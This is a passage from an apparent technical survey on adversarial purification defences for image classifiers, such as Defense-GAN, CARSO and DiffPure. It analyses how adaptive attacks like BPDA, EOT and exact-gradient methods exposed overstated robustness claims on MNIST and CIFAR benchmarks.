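Both columns use the same purifier, loss and type of attack. Training on Carlini-Wagner images gave good protection against old Carlini-Wagner images but almost none against new ones. Nguyen and colleagues took the 95.42% as a sign that the attack depends heavily on the exact position of the classifier's boundary, so that even a slight shift defeats images made earlier.

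They then tried to close the gap over several rounds. In each round they attacked the current system, added the resulting images to all the earlier ones and trained another purifier. Accuracy under a fresh FGSM attack rose from 0.72% with no purifier to 13.70% after one round, 43.39% after three and 56.57% after five, while accuracy on clean images stayed close to 98%. FGSM takes only one step, so these figures don't show how the system would do against PGD. On CIFAR-10 the procedure came to need too much computation within two rounds.

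Repeated rounds brought only a very small improvement against the Carlini-Wagner attack, and Nguyen and colleagues call their purifier "not practical" for attacks with such small perturbations. In their explanation, each round trains the purifier on the images the attack has found. FGSM images lie far from the originals and cover a large region, but Carlini-Wagner images lie just across the boundary and reveal only a thin layer of errors. Removing all the errors this way would take a huge number of rounds.

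As a second defence, they therefore added random noise with a variance of 1 to the classifier's logits. Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was then 93.60% on MNIST and 77.70% on CIFAR-10, but FGSM still reduced it to 0.74% and 4.19%. The noise obscures the decision boundary, which hinders an attack that stops there, but it doesn't move the boundary.

When Nguyen and colleagues let the attacker average the logits over 5,000 queries, accuracy on MNIST fell only to 82.07%, which they took as evidence that the defence holds. But averaging reduces noise only during the attacker's search. With $\kappa = 0$, even a perfect search ends where the two leading logits are almost equal, so fresh noise at test time restores the correct class about half the time. Raising $\kappa$ to 5 would put the target class's lead at about 3.5 times the typical noise in the difference between two logits, so the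 noise would rarely reverse it.

The distortion figures in this paper are best ignored. With the stated limit of 0.03, FGSM can change an MNIST image by an L2 distance of at most 0.84, but the paper reports 14.99.

### What the defenders had claimed

Only some of these failures contradict the designers' claims. Meng and Chen claimed that MagNet was secure only against a grey-box attacker, and reported that it fails against one with full knowledge. They argued that any imperfect classifier must have adversarial examples, so the most a defender can do is make them hard to find. Carlini and Wagner's attack contradicts the grey-box claim because it stays within the limits Meng and Chen set for the attacker.

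Adversarial examples may be unavoidable for any imperfect classifier, but that doesn't explain why the ones found for MagNet were so close to the original images. Classifiers trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, are also imperfect. Yet those that Zhou and colleagues tested keep more than 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who has full knowledge and stays within the usual limit on changes to the image.

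Liao and colleagues, however, had tested the guided denoiser only against oblivious attacks. They argued that defences against attackers without full access matter more because such attackers are more common in practice. An accuracy of 0% under an end-to-end attack doesn't show that their results against oblivious attacks were wrong.

Athalye and Carlini replied that security against oblivious attacks isn't useful. In earlier work, Carlini had helped define the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak opponent, which some defences still couldn't stop. Athalye and Carlini add that a black-box attacker may well know about the defence and lack only its exact parameters. In their experience, defences that fail against attackers with full knowledge also tend to fail in black-box tests. MagNet is one example, since copies of the defence were almost as useful to the attacker as the original. Keeping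 the weights secret gives little protection if anyone can train a similar purifier, so Liao and colleagues' position depends on keeping the purifier's existence or design secret too.

### Training on attacks through the whole pipeline

Some defenders changed the purifier's training instead of the threat model. If the attacker searches for the worst input to $f(G(x))$, the purifier can train on the results of that search:

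$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(G(x+\delta)), y\big)\Big]$$

This is the objective of adversarial training, except that the purifier's weights change instead of the classifier's. The training images can't be made in advance, because each update to $G$ changes which perturbations work. Liao and colleagues had suggested a similar method as future work, in which a second network generates attacks during training.

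Zhou and colleagues retrained APE-GAN and the guided denoiser on attacks that differentiate through the defence, keeping each defence's original loss. This made both defences more robust, but the classifier was still less robust with either defence than alone.

Zhou and colleagues train their own purifier by searching at each step for the image within the limit that, once purified, changes the classifier's internal responses the most. They then update the purifier, giving the feature loss more weight where the classifier is unsure of the clean image. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack on the whole pipeline at 8/255. The classifiers were all adversarially trained, by different methods. For the last column, Zhou and colleagues trained the purifier together with a classifier, then placed it in front of the classifiers in the table.

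| Training method of the classifier | No purifier | Purifier | Purifier from joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.29% | 41.65% | 43.89% |
| MMA | 43.56% | 41.73% | 42.82% |
| MART | 48.54% | 46.75% | 48.29% |

The purifier no longer does much damage, but its best result is only 0.6 points above the result without one. The robustness in every row comes from the classifier.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN*, trained the generator and classifier together from the start. Their discriminator also serves as the classifier, and they made the training images with PGD attacks through both the generator and the classifier. The generator's loss contains a discriminator term, a feature loss and a class-label loss. For comparison, they adversarially trained the same networks without a generator.

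The generator helped on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers in street photographs, at every training limit. On CIFAR-10, the result depended on the limit. With training at 2/255, the system with a generator in front of the classifier was more accurate than a plain ResNet-18 at every perturbation size tested. With training at 8/255, the limit that most CIFAR-10 papers use, it was less accurate at every size.

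Lin and colleagues trained the purifier on attacks and also damaged the image at random. Their formula uses the perturbation that maximises the classifier's error after purification, but in practice they approximated it with FGSM. They compared three kinds of damage, with and without the training on attacks, in front of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All the figures are for 20-step PGD.

| Damage before purification | L-infinity limit 8/255, before and after training | L2 limit 1.0 with EOT, before and after training |
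|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 0.00% and 36.72% | 15.04% and 22.46% |
| Noise and random mask | 70.90% and 84.57% | 63.09% and 68.75% |
| Noise and several masks in turn | 70.70% and 72.07% | 26.17% and 41.60% |

The training improved accuracy in every row of the table, but noise and masking without the training still gave about 70% in the first test. These attacks used the kind of BPDA that greatly overstated the guided denoiser's robustness in Kang and colleagues' tests, so the table's figures are loose upper bounds on robustness.

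With the single random mask, the trained purifier kept 87.89% accuracy under a 100-step attack that Lin and colleagues label CW, but only 36.72% under PGD. Testing with the CW attack alone would have made the purifier look much more robust than it was.

### Whether a new loss was ever enough

In none of these experiments did changing the loss alone make a purifier robust to adaptive attacks. With both the retrained purifiers from Zhou and colleagues and the repeated rounds from Nguyen and colleagues, robustness rose when the training attacks changed, even though the loss stayed the same. Purifiers with more elaborate losses, such as the guided denoiser and CAP-GAN, lost nearly all their advantage under exact gradients.

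Zhou and colleagues removed parts of their loss and found that the loss matters once the purifier trains on the right attacks. Lin and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of the loss and the training images in a single defence. When they added the classifier term to the loss, training the purifier on clean images gave the best clean accuracy, and training it on attacked images gave the best robust accuracy. The classifier term helped most against attacks when the purifier trained on attacked images.

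### CARSO

The highest end-to-end figures come from CARSO, a defence introduced in *Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness* (2023). An adversarially trained classifier first processes the image. Unlike the earlier purifiers, CARSO's purifier receives only the responses of the classifier's layers, not the image. The purifier uses these responses and a random code to generate an estimate of the clean image. CARSO generates eight such estimates, runs each through the same classifier and combines the results.

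CARSO's purifier is the decoder of a variational auto-encoder, which can generate new images from random codes. CARSO uses this decoder instead of a diffusion model because an attacker can differentiate through it exactly, which makes the test fairer. Its training loss combines an image loss, the pixel-by-pixel cross-entropy between the output and the clean image, with a term that keeps the random codes close to a normal distribution. The training attacks are FGSM and PGD on the classifier alone. CARSO's results therefore don't come from a response loss or from training on attacks through the pipeline.

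The defence's designers tested it with the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences. This version runs through the whole system for 100 steps, averages gradients over 20 random draws and uses the cross-entropy and DLR losses. They tested the classifier alone with standard AutoAttack. Both attacks had a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Dataset | Classifier alone, clean | Classifier alone, attacked | CARSO, clean | CARSO, attacked |
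|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% | 86.86% | 76.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% | 39.18% | 68.06% | 66.65% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 65.19% | 31.30% | 56.32% | 53.56% |

CARSO lowers clean accuracy by five to nine points and appears to raise robust accuracy by eight to 27 points. Under a second attack on CIFAR-10, PGD with EOT, its accuracy was 76.89%. That attack comes from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), which also found that adding a diffusion purifier to an adversarially trained classifier made it less robust. For comparison, the CARSO paper cites a diffusion purifier from *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) that scored 78.12% under AutoAttack but only 66.41% under PGD with EOT.

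The CARSO figures for the two harder datasets look too good. On CIFAR-100 the attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by 35 points but CARSO's by only 1.4. On TinyImageNet-200 CARSO lost 2.8 points, and on CIFAR-10, the easiest of the three, it lost 10.7. A defence would normally lose more on harder datasets, where the classes are more alike. The attack may have missed many adversarial examples.

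The way CARSO combines its eight guesses might cause this. With $l_i^\alpha$ for the logit of class $i$ on guess $\alpha$, the final probability is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{\alpha=1}^{8} e^{e^{l_i^\alpha}}$$

where $Z$ here makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the same as adding up $e^{l}$ over the guesses and applying a softmax to the sums. If all eight guesses had logits of 5, 3 and 0, the sums would be about 1,187, 161 and 8. The gap between the first two is over 1,000, and a gap of 30 is already enough to make the cross-entropy gradient almost vanish. An attack on the cross-entropy of these final probabilities would have very little gradient to follow. The DLR loss copes better with large logits, but the exponentials still concentrate its gradient on the most confident guesses.

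The CARSO paper reports two checks for gradient masking. AutoAttack's built-in diagnostics gave no warning, and raising the perturbation limit to 0.95 reduced accuracy to below 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and to about 1% or less on the other two datasets. The second check is weak, because an attacker with a limit of 0.95 can replace almost the entire image even with poor gradients. A better check would be to attack the average of the eight sets of logits, taken before the exponentials, with a limit of 8/255, and then test the resulting images on the complete system.

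## Attacks on generators that search for a matching image

CARSO uses a purifier that an attacker can differentiate exactly. Defense-GAN, the purifier from Samangouei and colleagues, is much harder to differentiate because it runs a new optimisation for every image. Its high scores against the Carlini-Wagner attack came largely from this difficulty, and they fell once attackers found ways around it.

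### One loss for training and another for the search

Samangouei and colleagues trained Defense-GAN's generator $g$ on clean images only, using the Wasserstein form of the GAN loss:

$$\min_g \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[D(g(z))\big]$$

Here the discriminator $D$ outputs a score, which can be any number, instead of a probability. It learns to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, while the generator learns to narrow it. A penalty keeps the score from changing too steeply between similar images, since otherwise the discriminator could widen the gap without limit. Samangouei and colleagues preferred this loss because it makes GAN training more stable.

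The second loss matters only at test time, when the generator's weights no longer change. For an input image $x$, Defense-GAN looks for the code

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert g(z) - x \rVert_2^2$$

in three steps:

1. Draw $R$ random codes as starting points.
2. From each one, take $L$ steps of gradient descent on the search loss.
3. Keep the code whose image lies closest to $x$, and give $g(z^*)$ to the classifier.

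The main experiments used 200 steps and 10 starts.

The search loss is a squared error, like APE-GAN's pixel loss, but it compares the output with the attacked image because the clean original isn't available at test time, so a lower loss is not always better. On MNIST images attacked with FGSM through a substitute classifier, accuracy rose from 79.6% with 25 search steps to 93.3% with 400, then fell to 90.8% with 1,600. Accuracy on clean images kept rising, to 99.6%. Samangouei and colleagues explain that accuracy on attacked images drops because a long search starts to reproduce the perturbation.

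The training loss determines which images the generator can produce, and the search loss picks one of them. Neither loss involves the classifier.

### The reported Carlini-Wagner results

Samangouei and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on four MNIST classifiers. They assumed an attacker who knows every detail of the defence, even the random starting codes.

| Classifier | Clean images | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, MagNet | Attacked, Defense-GAN |
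|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.7% | 14.1% | 3.8% | 98.9% |
| B | 96.2% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 91.6% |
| C | 99.6% | 12.6% | 2.5% | 98.9% |
| D | 99.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 98.3% |

On CelebA, a set of face photographs that the classifiers sorted by gender, accuracy under the attack was between 74.7% and 82.1%.

In the third column, classifier A's 14.1% accuracy without any defence suggests a problem, because an attack with no distortion limit should almost always succeed. Samangouei and colleagues ran the attack for only 100 steps with $c$ fixed at 100, instead of searching for the best $c$ as Carlini and Wagner had done. The attack's near-total failure against Defense-GAN is a stronger sign of a problem.

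### Differentiating through 200 steps

Samangouei and colleagues argued that Defense-GAN resists gradient attacks because the attacker has to "un-roll" the search. Each step computes a new code from the old one and the image:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta\, \nabla_z \lVert g(z_k) - x \rVert_2^2$$

The image $x$ appears in every step, so it affects the final code by $L$ different routes. Write $A_k$ for the derivative of the new code with respect to the old one, and $B_k$ for its derivative with respect to the image. The chain rule then gives

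$$\frac{dz_L}{dx} = B_{L-1} + A_{L-1}B_{L-2} + A_{L-1}A_{L-2}B_{L-3} + \dots$$

With 200 steps, the last term in this sum contains 199 factors of $A$. If each factor shrinks a change by 10%, together they reduce it to less than a billionth of its original size, while factors that each enlarge it by 10% multiply it by over 100 million and amplify rounding errors too. The attacker also needs memory and time for all 200 steps.

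As evidence, Samangouei and colleagues point out that classifier A's accuracy under FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200. But a longer search also reproduces clean images better. On another classifier, the same increase in steps raised accuracy on clean images from 92.7% to 98.6%, so the improvement under FGSM may have had little to do with gradients.

Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, give a second reason why the gradients are poor. Many different inputs have the same closest generated image, so small changes to the input often leave the output unchanged. Alirezaei and Tasdizen therefore expect the gradient to be very small almost everywhere.

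This holds only for some directions. In the earlier example, the correct class leads by $2 - 4a - 3b$, where $a$ and $b$ measure movement in two perpendicular directions. Suppose the generator can produce any value of $a$ but only $b = 0$. A perfect search sets $b$ to zero and leaves $a$ unchanged. The shortest attack on the bare classifier, with $a = 0.32$ and $b = 0.24$, fails because the correct class leads by 0.72 after purification. But an attacker who moves only in the first direction reaches the boundary at $a = 0.5$, and the search does not change the attacked image. The defence has raised the necessary distortion from 0.4 to 0.5.

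### BPDA

Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, for defences whose gradients are missing or useless. The exact gradient of the attack loss $\ell$ through a purifier $G$ is $J_G(x')^\top \nabla_u \ell$, where $u = G(x')$ is the purified image. BPDA replaces the purifier's Jacobian with that of a differentiable stand-in $s$ that behaves similarly:

$$\nabla_{x'}\, \ell \approx J_s(x')^\top\, \nabla_u\, \ell \,\Big|_{\,u = G(x')}$$

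A purifier's output should resemble its input, so the simplest stand-in is the identity, $s(x) = x$, whose Jacobian changes nothing. Each step of the attack then works as follows:

1. Run the real purifier on the current image $x'$ to get $u$.
2. Run the classifier on $u$ and compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to $u$.
3. Apply this gradient to $x'$ as if the purifier had not been there.
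4. Repeat from the new $x'$.

BPDA must run the real purifier in the first step, because using the identity there too would make it an oblivious attack. The individual gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA usually needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, but Athalye and colleagues found that the errors tend to average out.

They don't always do so. In the two-direction example, the identity stand-in gives a gradient of $(4, 3)$, while the true gradient through the search is $(4, 0)$. The attacker therefore also moves in the second direction, where the search cancels the movement, and reaches the boundary at $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.375$, a distance of 0.625. An adversarial example exists at a distance of 0.5, but if the attack were limited to a distance of 0.55, BPDA would fail and the defence would look robust.

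### PixelDefend

PixelDefend, another search-based purifier, was much more vulnerable to BPDA. It uses a PixelCNN, a network that Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained on clean images to predict each colour value from the values before it. The purifier goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a fixed distance, 16 levels on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet classifier and attacks limited to 8 levels, it kept 78% accuracy on Carlini-Wagner images and 46% under the strongest attack tested. Song and colleagues also tried to attack an unrolled version of the whole system, but the gradients vanished and the resulting images were identical to the originals. This attempt took about 10 hours for 100 images. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9% at essentially the same attack limit. The identity function was probably a good stand-in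 for the purifier because PixelDefend can't move any value by more than 16 levels.

### Adversarial images inside the generator's range

For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues first asked whether a perfect search would protect the classifier. They looked for adversarial examples among the images that the generator itself can produce, by minimising

$$\lVert g(z) - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell\big(g(z)\big)$$

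over the code $z$. This is the Carlini-Wagner objective with $g(z)$ in place of $x'$. Its gradient passes through the generator only once, so there is no search to unroll. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, because the closest generated image to $g(z)$ is $g(z)$ itself.

The attack succeeded on every MNIST image, reducing accuracy to 0%. The mean L2 distortion was 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for the classifier without a defence. Athalye and colleagues divide the L2 distance by the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so these figures correspond to ordinary distances of about 2.1 and 1.45. Exact projection onto the generator's range therefore raised the distortion by almost half. Training on clean images with a Wasserstein loss had not removed the adversarial examples from that range.

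The same images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search is imperfect, so when given $g(z)$, it usually finds a nearby code and outputs a slightly different image. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA to attack the real search. Accuracy fell to 55%, with a distortion of up to 0.0051 per pixel, or about 4.0 in total. Spread evenly, that is roughly 36 colour levels per pixel, which is large but leaves most MNIST digits readable.

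The principle behind Defense-GAN gave no protection, but the actual program still classified more than half the attacked images correctly. Carlini presented closing this gap as an open challenge in a 2018 talk.

### Averaging over random changes

The successful attack also uses expectation over transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced EOT to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles. An ImageNet classifier labelled the paper's 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and correctly in only two.

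An ordinary attack raises the loss for one fixed input. EOT raises the average loss over a distribution $T$ of random changes $t$, such as rotations, noise or a defence's own random choices. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from $n$ samples:

$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\ell(t(x'))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'}\, \ell\big(t_i(x')\big)$$

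At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw $n$ new random changes.
2. Apply each one to the current image and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Average the gradients and move the image accordingly.

EOT draws new random changes each time, so the attack can't fit itself to a few particular ones. Athalye and colleagues demonstrated this on a defence that randomly resizes and pads ImageNet pictures. Its designers had attacked it using a small fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had called a larger attack computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%. Attacks on diffusion purifiers also need to average over random draws, because these purifiers add random noise to every image.

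### The latent-space attack

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, went back to images that the generator can produce, and used EOT to make them survive the imperfect search. They choose the code that solves

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\max_{i \neq y} Z(v)_i - Z(v)_y\right], \qquad v = g(z) + \sigma \frac{\tau}{\lVert \tau \rVert_2}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \frac{\lVert g(z) - x \rVert_2}{784} \le 0.0051$$

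The expression in brackets is the margin loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack, in its untargeted form. The vector $\tau$ is random noise, rescaled so that its length is always $\sigma$. In practice the attack runs like this:

1. Find the code whose image is closest to the original $x$, and start there.
2. Generate the image $g(z)$ and add 100 different noise vectors to it.
3. Add up the margin losses of the 100 noisy images, and include a penalty if $g(z)$ is too far from $x$.
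4. Change the code to raise the total, and make the penalty heavier for as long as the image exceeds the limit.
5. After several restarts, submit the image with the highest margin loss, without the noise.

The attacker uses random noise to approximate the errors of Defense-GAN's search instead of differentiating through the search. An image that stays misclassified under 100 random changes is likely to stay misclassified when the search returns a slightly different code. The approximation is crude because the noise can change an image in any direction, while the search can only return images the generator can produce.

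The two-direction example shows the effect of the noise. An attack that stops at the boundary ends at $a = 0.5$. If the search can be wrong by up to 0.1, it may return $a = 0.4$, and the correct class leads again by 0.4. An attacker who allows for this error continues to $a = 0.6$, where the search can no longer undo the attack. On MNIST there was plenty of room to do this, because adversarial images in the generator's range needed a distance of about 2.1 on average and the limit was 4.0.

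Jalal and colleagues reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images to 3%, using $\sigma = 0.5$ and the same search settings as Athalye and colleagues (20,000 steps and 20 starts). With the original 200 steps and 10 starts, the search varied more from run to run, so they tried six larger values of $\sigma$, from 1 to 3.5, for each image. This reduced accuracy to 5%. Trying several values gives the attacker more than one chance against a randomised defence, which may account for a little of that success.

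| Attack on Defense-GAN, MNIST | Search settings | Distortion limit per pixel | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, Samangouei and colleagues | 200 steps, 10 starts | none | 91.6% to 98.9% |
| BPDA, Athalye and colleagues | 20,000 steps, 20 starts | 0.0051 | 55% |
| Latent-space attack, Jalal and colleagues | 20,000 steps, 20 starts | 0.0051 | 3% |
| Latent-space attack, Jalal and colleagues | 200 steps, 10 starts | 0.0051 | 5% |

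Jalal and colleagues give the original claim as 96%. They also describe 0.0051 as the average distortion of the BPDA attack, whereas Athalye and colleagues call it the maximum. If 0.0051 was the average, the latent-space attack succeeded under a stricter limit than the BPDA attack did.

### Why a failed search looked like robustness

The 55% figure reflects a limit of BPDA. The latent-space attack used the same dataset, search settings and distortion budget, so most of the images that survived BPDA must have had adversarial examples within that budget.

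Defense-GAN's search had hidden the adversarial images in the generator's range in two ways. Its many steps made the gradients unreliable for attackers who unrolled it, and its errors moved adversarial images that lay just past the decision boundary back to the correct side. The errors stop helping when the attacker places images further past the boundary. Because the defence relies on these errors, a more accurate search would weaken it, and a perfect search would leave it with no accuracy against adversarial images from the generator's range.

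The argument about unrolling turned out to be weaker than it looked as well. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, found a way to differentiate through the search without unrolling all of it. At a minimum of the search loss $S(z, x) = \lVert g(z) - x \rVert_2^2$, the gradient with respect to $z$ is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{dx} = -\left(\nabla^2_{zz} S\right)^{-1} \nabla^2_{zx} S$$

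This formula uses only the final code, regardless of how many steps the search took. Inverting the first matrix at every step of the attack takes a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues approximate the result. They let the search finish, take five steps back up from the solution, then descend again and differentiate only through that short descent.

This can work because the last few steps can contribute most of the sum for the unrolled search. If every factor $A$ is 0.9, the last 22 of the 200 steps contribute about 90% of the total. Chen and colleagues also choose the largest step size that still leads to the same solution, so that five steps cover as much of the search as possible.

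They compared their attack with BPDA on the simplified task of telling the digits 3 and 5 apart, using generators with codes of different lengths. The figures are mean L2 distortions for pixel values between −1 and 1, so halving them makes them comparable with the MNIST distances above.

| Attack | 8 numbers per code | 16 numbers per code | 32 numbers per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short descent | 5.76 | 5.64 | 5.57 |
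| BPDA | 11.60 | 9.24 | 7.13 |

BPDA with the identity assumes that the generated image is close to the attacked one. A generator with a short code can't reproduce its input well, so this assumption fails and BPDA needs up to twice the distortion. The three defences are almost equal under the better attack, but testing them with BPDA alone would make the weakest generator appear to give the best protection.

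### Later tests of Defense-GAN

BPDA results also depend on who runs the attack. *Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up involving two of Defense-GAN's designers, trains an encoder to supply a good starting code for the search. In its tests, Defense-GAN kept 79% accuracy on MNIST under BPDA, compared with the 55% that Athalye and colleagues had found.

The follow-up also includes Carlini-Wagner attacks on the classifier alone. Defense-GAN kept 96% accuracy on those MNIST images, compared with 83% on FGSM images, so the Carlini-Wagner attack was again easier to undo when it targeted only the classifier.

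Defense-GAN lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95% to 44% because the generator couldn't reproduce the photographs well enough. The new encoder raised accuracy to 66%. A search-based purifier's accuracy is limited by its generator, and the GANs in these tests were adequate for digits but not for small colour photographs.

Jalal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the images their attack found. They searched for pairs of codes whose images look alike but receive different labels, and alternated this with ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST, with an L2 limit of 1.5, accuracy under 40-step PGD rose to 96.26%, against 91.88% for TRADES. The resulting classifier needs no purifier at test time, so its score doesn't depend on a search that might fail. But when the limit rose to 2.5, well beyond the one used in training, accuracy fell by only about one point,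 to 95.21%, while TRADES fell by 22 points. The drop may be so small because PGD was a weak attack on the new classifier. The latent-space attack's success against Defense-GAN is a good reason to try a stronger one.

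## Diffusion purifiers and the difficulty of attacking them

Like Defense-GAN, diffusion purifiers run a long procedure on every image, but they add random noise and then remove it instead of searching for a matching image. Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known one, DiffPure, in 2022. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under an attack on the whole pipeline, five percentage points more than the best comparable classifier trained on attacked images. Attacks with better gradients later reduced this to about 46%.

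### Adding noise and taking it away

DiffPure uses a ready-made diffusion model. Time $t$ runs from 0, an ordinary image, to 1, pure noise, and the purifier goes only part of the way, to a chosen time $t^*$:

1. Shrink the attacked image $x'$ slightly and add Gaussian noise $n$, which gives $x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t^*}}\,n$. The number $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows.
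2. Use the network to estimate the noise in the current image.
3. Subtract a small part of that estimate and add a little fresh noise.
4. Repeat the last two steps until $t$ reaches 0, then classify the result.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.1, which takes 100 denoising steps. Purifying and classifying one image took 10.56 seconds, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone.

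At $t^* = 0.1$, the usual noise schedule gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.90. The noise has a standard deviation of about 41 colour levels, while an attack at 8/255 changes each pixel value by at most eight levels, so the noise hides the perturbation in any single pixel.

The noise doesn't hide an attack that is spread across the whole image. An attack that moves all 3,072 values by eight levels has an L2 size of about 443 levels, or 420 after diffusion scales down the pixel values. The noise along the attack's direction is typically 41 levels, about a tenth of that. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily closer together, but their theorem doesn't establish how close they are at $t^*$. The denoising network has to remove what remains of the attack.

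More noise hides more of the perturbation but also destroys more of the image. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.03% to 89.02% when $t^*$ rose from 0.075 to 0.1. Researchers are still looking for ways to use more noise. For example, *NADD* (2026) presents a purification method based on amplifying noise.

### The noise-prediction loss

The network learns from clean images $x$ with noise added to them. Its usual training loss is the squared error of its noise estimate $n_\theta$:

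$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,t,n}\,\big\lVert n - n_\theta\big(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,n,\; t\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Some diffusion models, including the one Nie and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, learn a rescaled version of the noise instead. This changes only how much weight each noise level gets in the training loss.

This is closely related to a pixel loss. Subtracting the estimated noise and undoing the shrinking gives an estimate $\hat x$ of the clean image, and its error is

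$$\lVert \hat x - x \rVert_2^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}\,\lVert n - n_\theta \rVert_2^2$$

At each noise level, the network therefore minimises the squared pixel error times a constant. Unlike APE-GAN's pixel loss, which needed attacked images, this loss needs neither attacks nor a classifier. It gives no extra weight to the small errors that change a classifier's decision.

DiffPure works well against oblivious attacks. When Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the bare CIFAR-10 classifier and purified the resulting images, accuracy was 89.58%, about the same as on clean images.

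### Comparing generators on faces

Nie and colleagues also compared DiffPure with other generators on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality face photographs. The classifier had to decide whether each person was smiling. The attack, BPDA with EOT, limited perturbations to 16/255 and approximated the purifier with the identity function.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Variational auto-encoder | 93.55% | 0.00% |
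| GAN, code found by search | 93.49% | 3.41% |
| GAN, code from an encoder, then search | 93.68% | 0.78% |
| GAN, code from an encoder only | 90.55% | 40.40% |
| Diffusion, $t^* = 0.4$ | 89.78% | 55.73% |
| Diffusion, $t^* = 0.5$ | 87.62% | 59.12% |

Diffusion did best, but random guessing would score 50% on a yes-or-no question. Diffusion's lead was clearer when the classifier had to detect eyeglasses: it reached 90.63%, compared with 75.00% for the best GAN.

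Robust accuracy in the table rises almost exactly as clean accuracy falls. Purifiers that reproduce their input faithfully may also reproduce the perturbation, which would make them poor defences. But BPDA also works best on such purifiers. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that BPDA assumes purified images lie close to clean ones, which may not hold for a diffusion purifier that redraws much of the face. Part of diffusion's lead in robust accuracy may therefore come from an attack that is poorly suited to it.

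Nie and colleagues' theory also doesn't guarantee that purification brings an image closer to the clean one. Their upper bound on the distance between the purified and clean images is the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with $t^*$, so it is never smaller than the distance before purification.

### Why exact gradients are expensive

In principle, an attacker can differentiate through every step of DiffPure. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, describe three obstacles:

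- **Depth.** Each denoising step runs a network with tens of layers, so the whole purifier has thousands, and gradients can vanish or explode on the way back.
- **Memory.** Ordinary backpropagation keeps the intermediate results of every layer, so the memory needed grows with the number of steps. An earlier implementation couldn't handle 30 steps on a professional graphics card.
- **Randomness.** Every run uses different noise and gives a different gradient, so the attacker needs EOT.

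Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation in the opposite direction. Solving the second equation carries the gradient back to the input and reconstructs the intermediate images along the way, so they don't have to be stored. However, the gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver. They checked the method on one-dimensional Gaussian data, where they could calculate the correct gradient, and found that the error shrank with the step size. This was an easy test, because the ideal denoiser for such data is linear.

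Kang, Song and Li used a form of checkpointing instead, which trades time for memory:

1. Run the purifier once and store only the image after each step.
2. Starting from the last step, run that step again from its stored input, this time keeping the results of its layers.
3. Backpropagate through this one step, then free the memory.
4. Move to the step before it and repeat.

This gives the exact gradient for the chosen noise, and the memory it needs hardly grows with the number of steps.

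### The same purifier under better attacks

Lee and Kim instead approximated the gradient by computing it through a shortened version of the purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They then tested the resulting images on the full purifier. Under the same attack, PGD with EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened purifier.

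Accuracy also depended on the attack. With the shortened purifier, it was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) suggest in *ADBM* that the defence's randomness may disrupt AutoAttack's automatic step-size rule. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also switched from AutoAttack to PGD with EOT and exact gradients.

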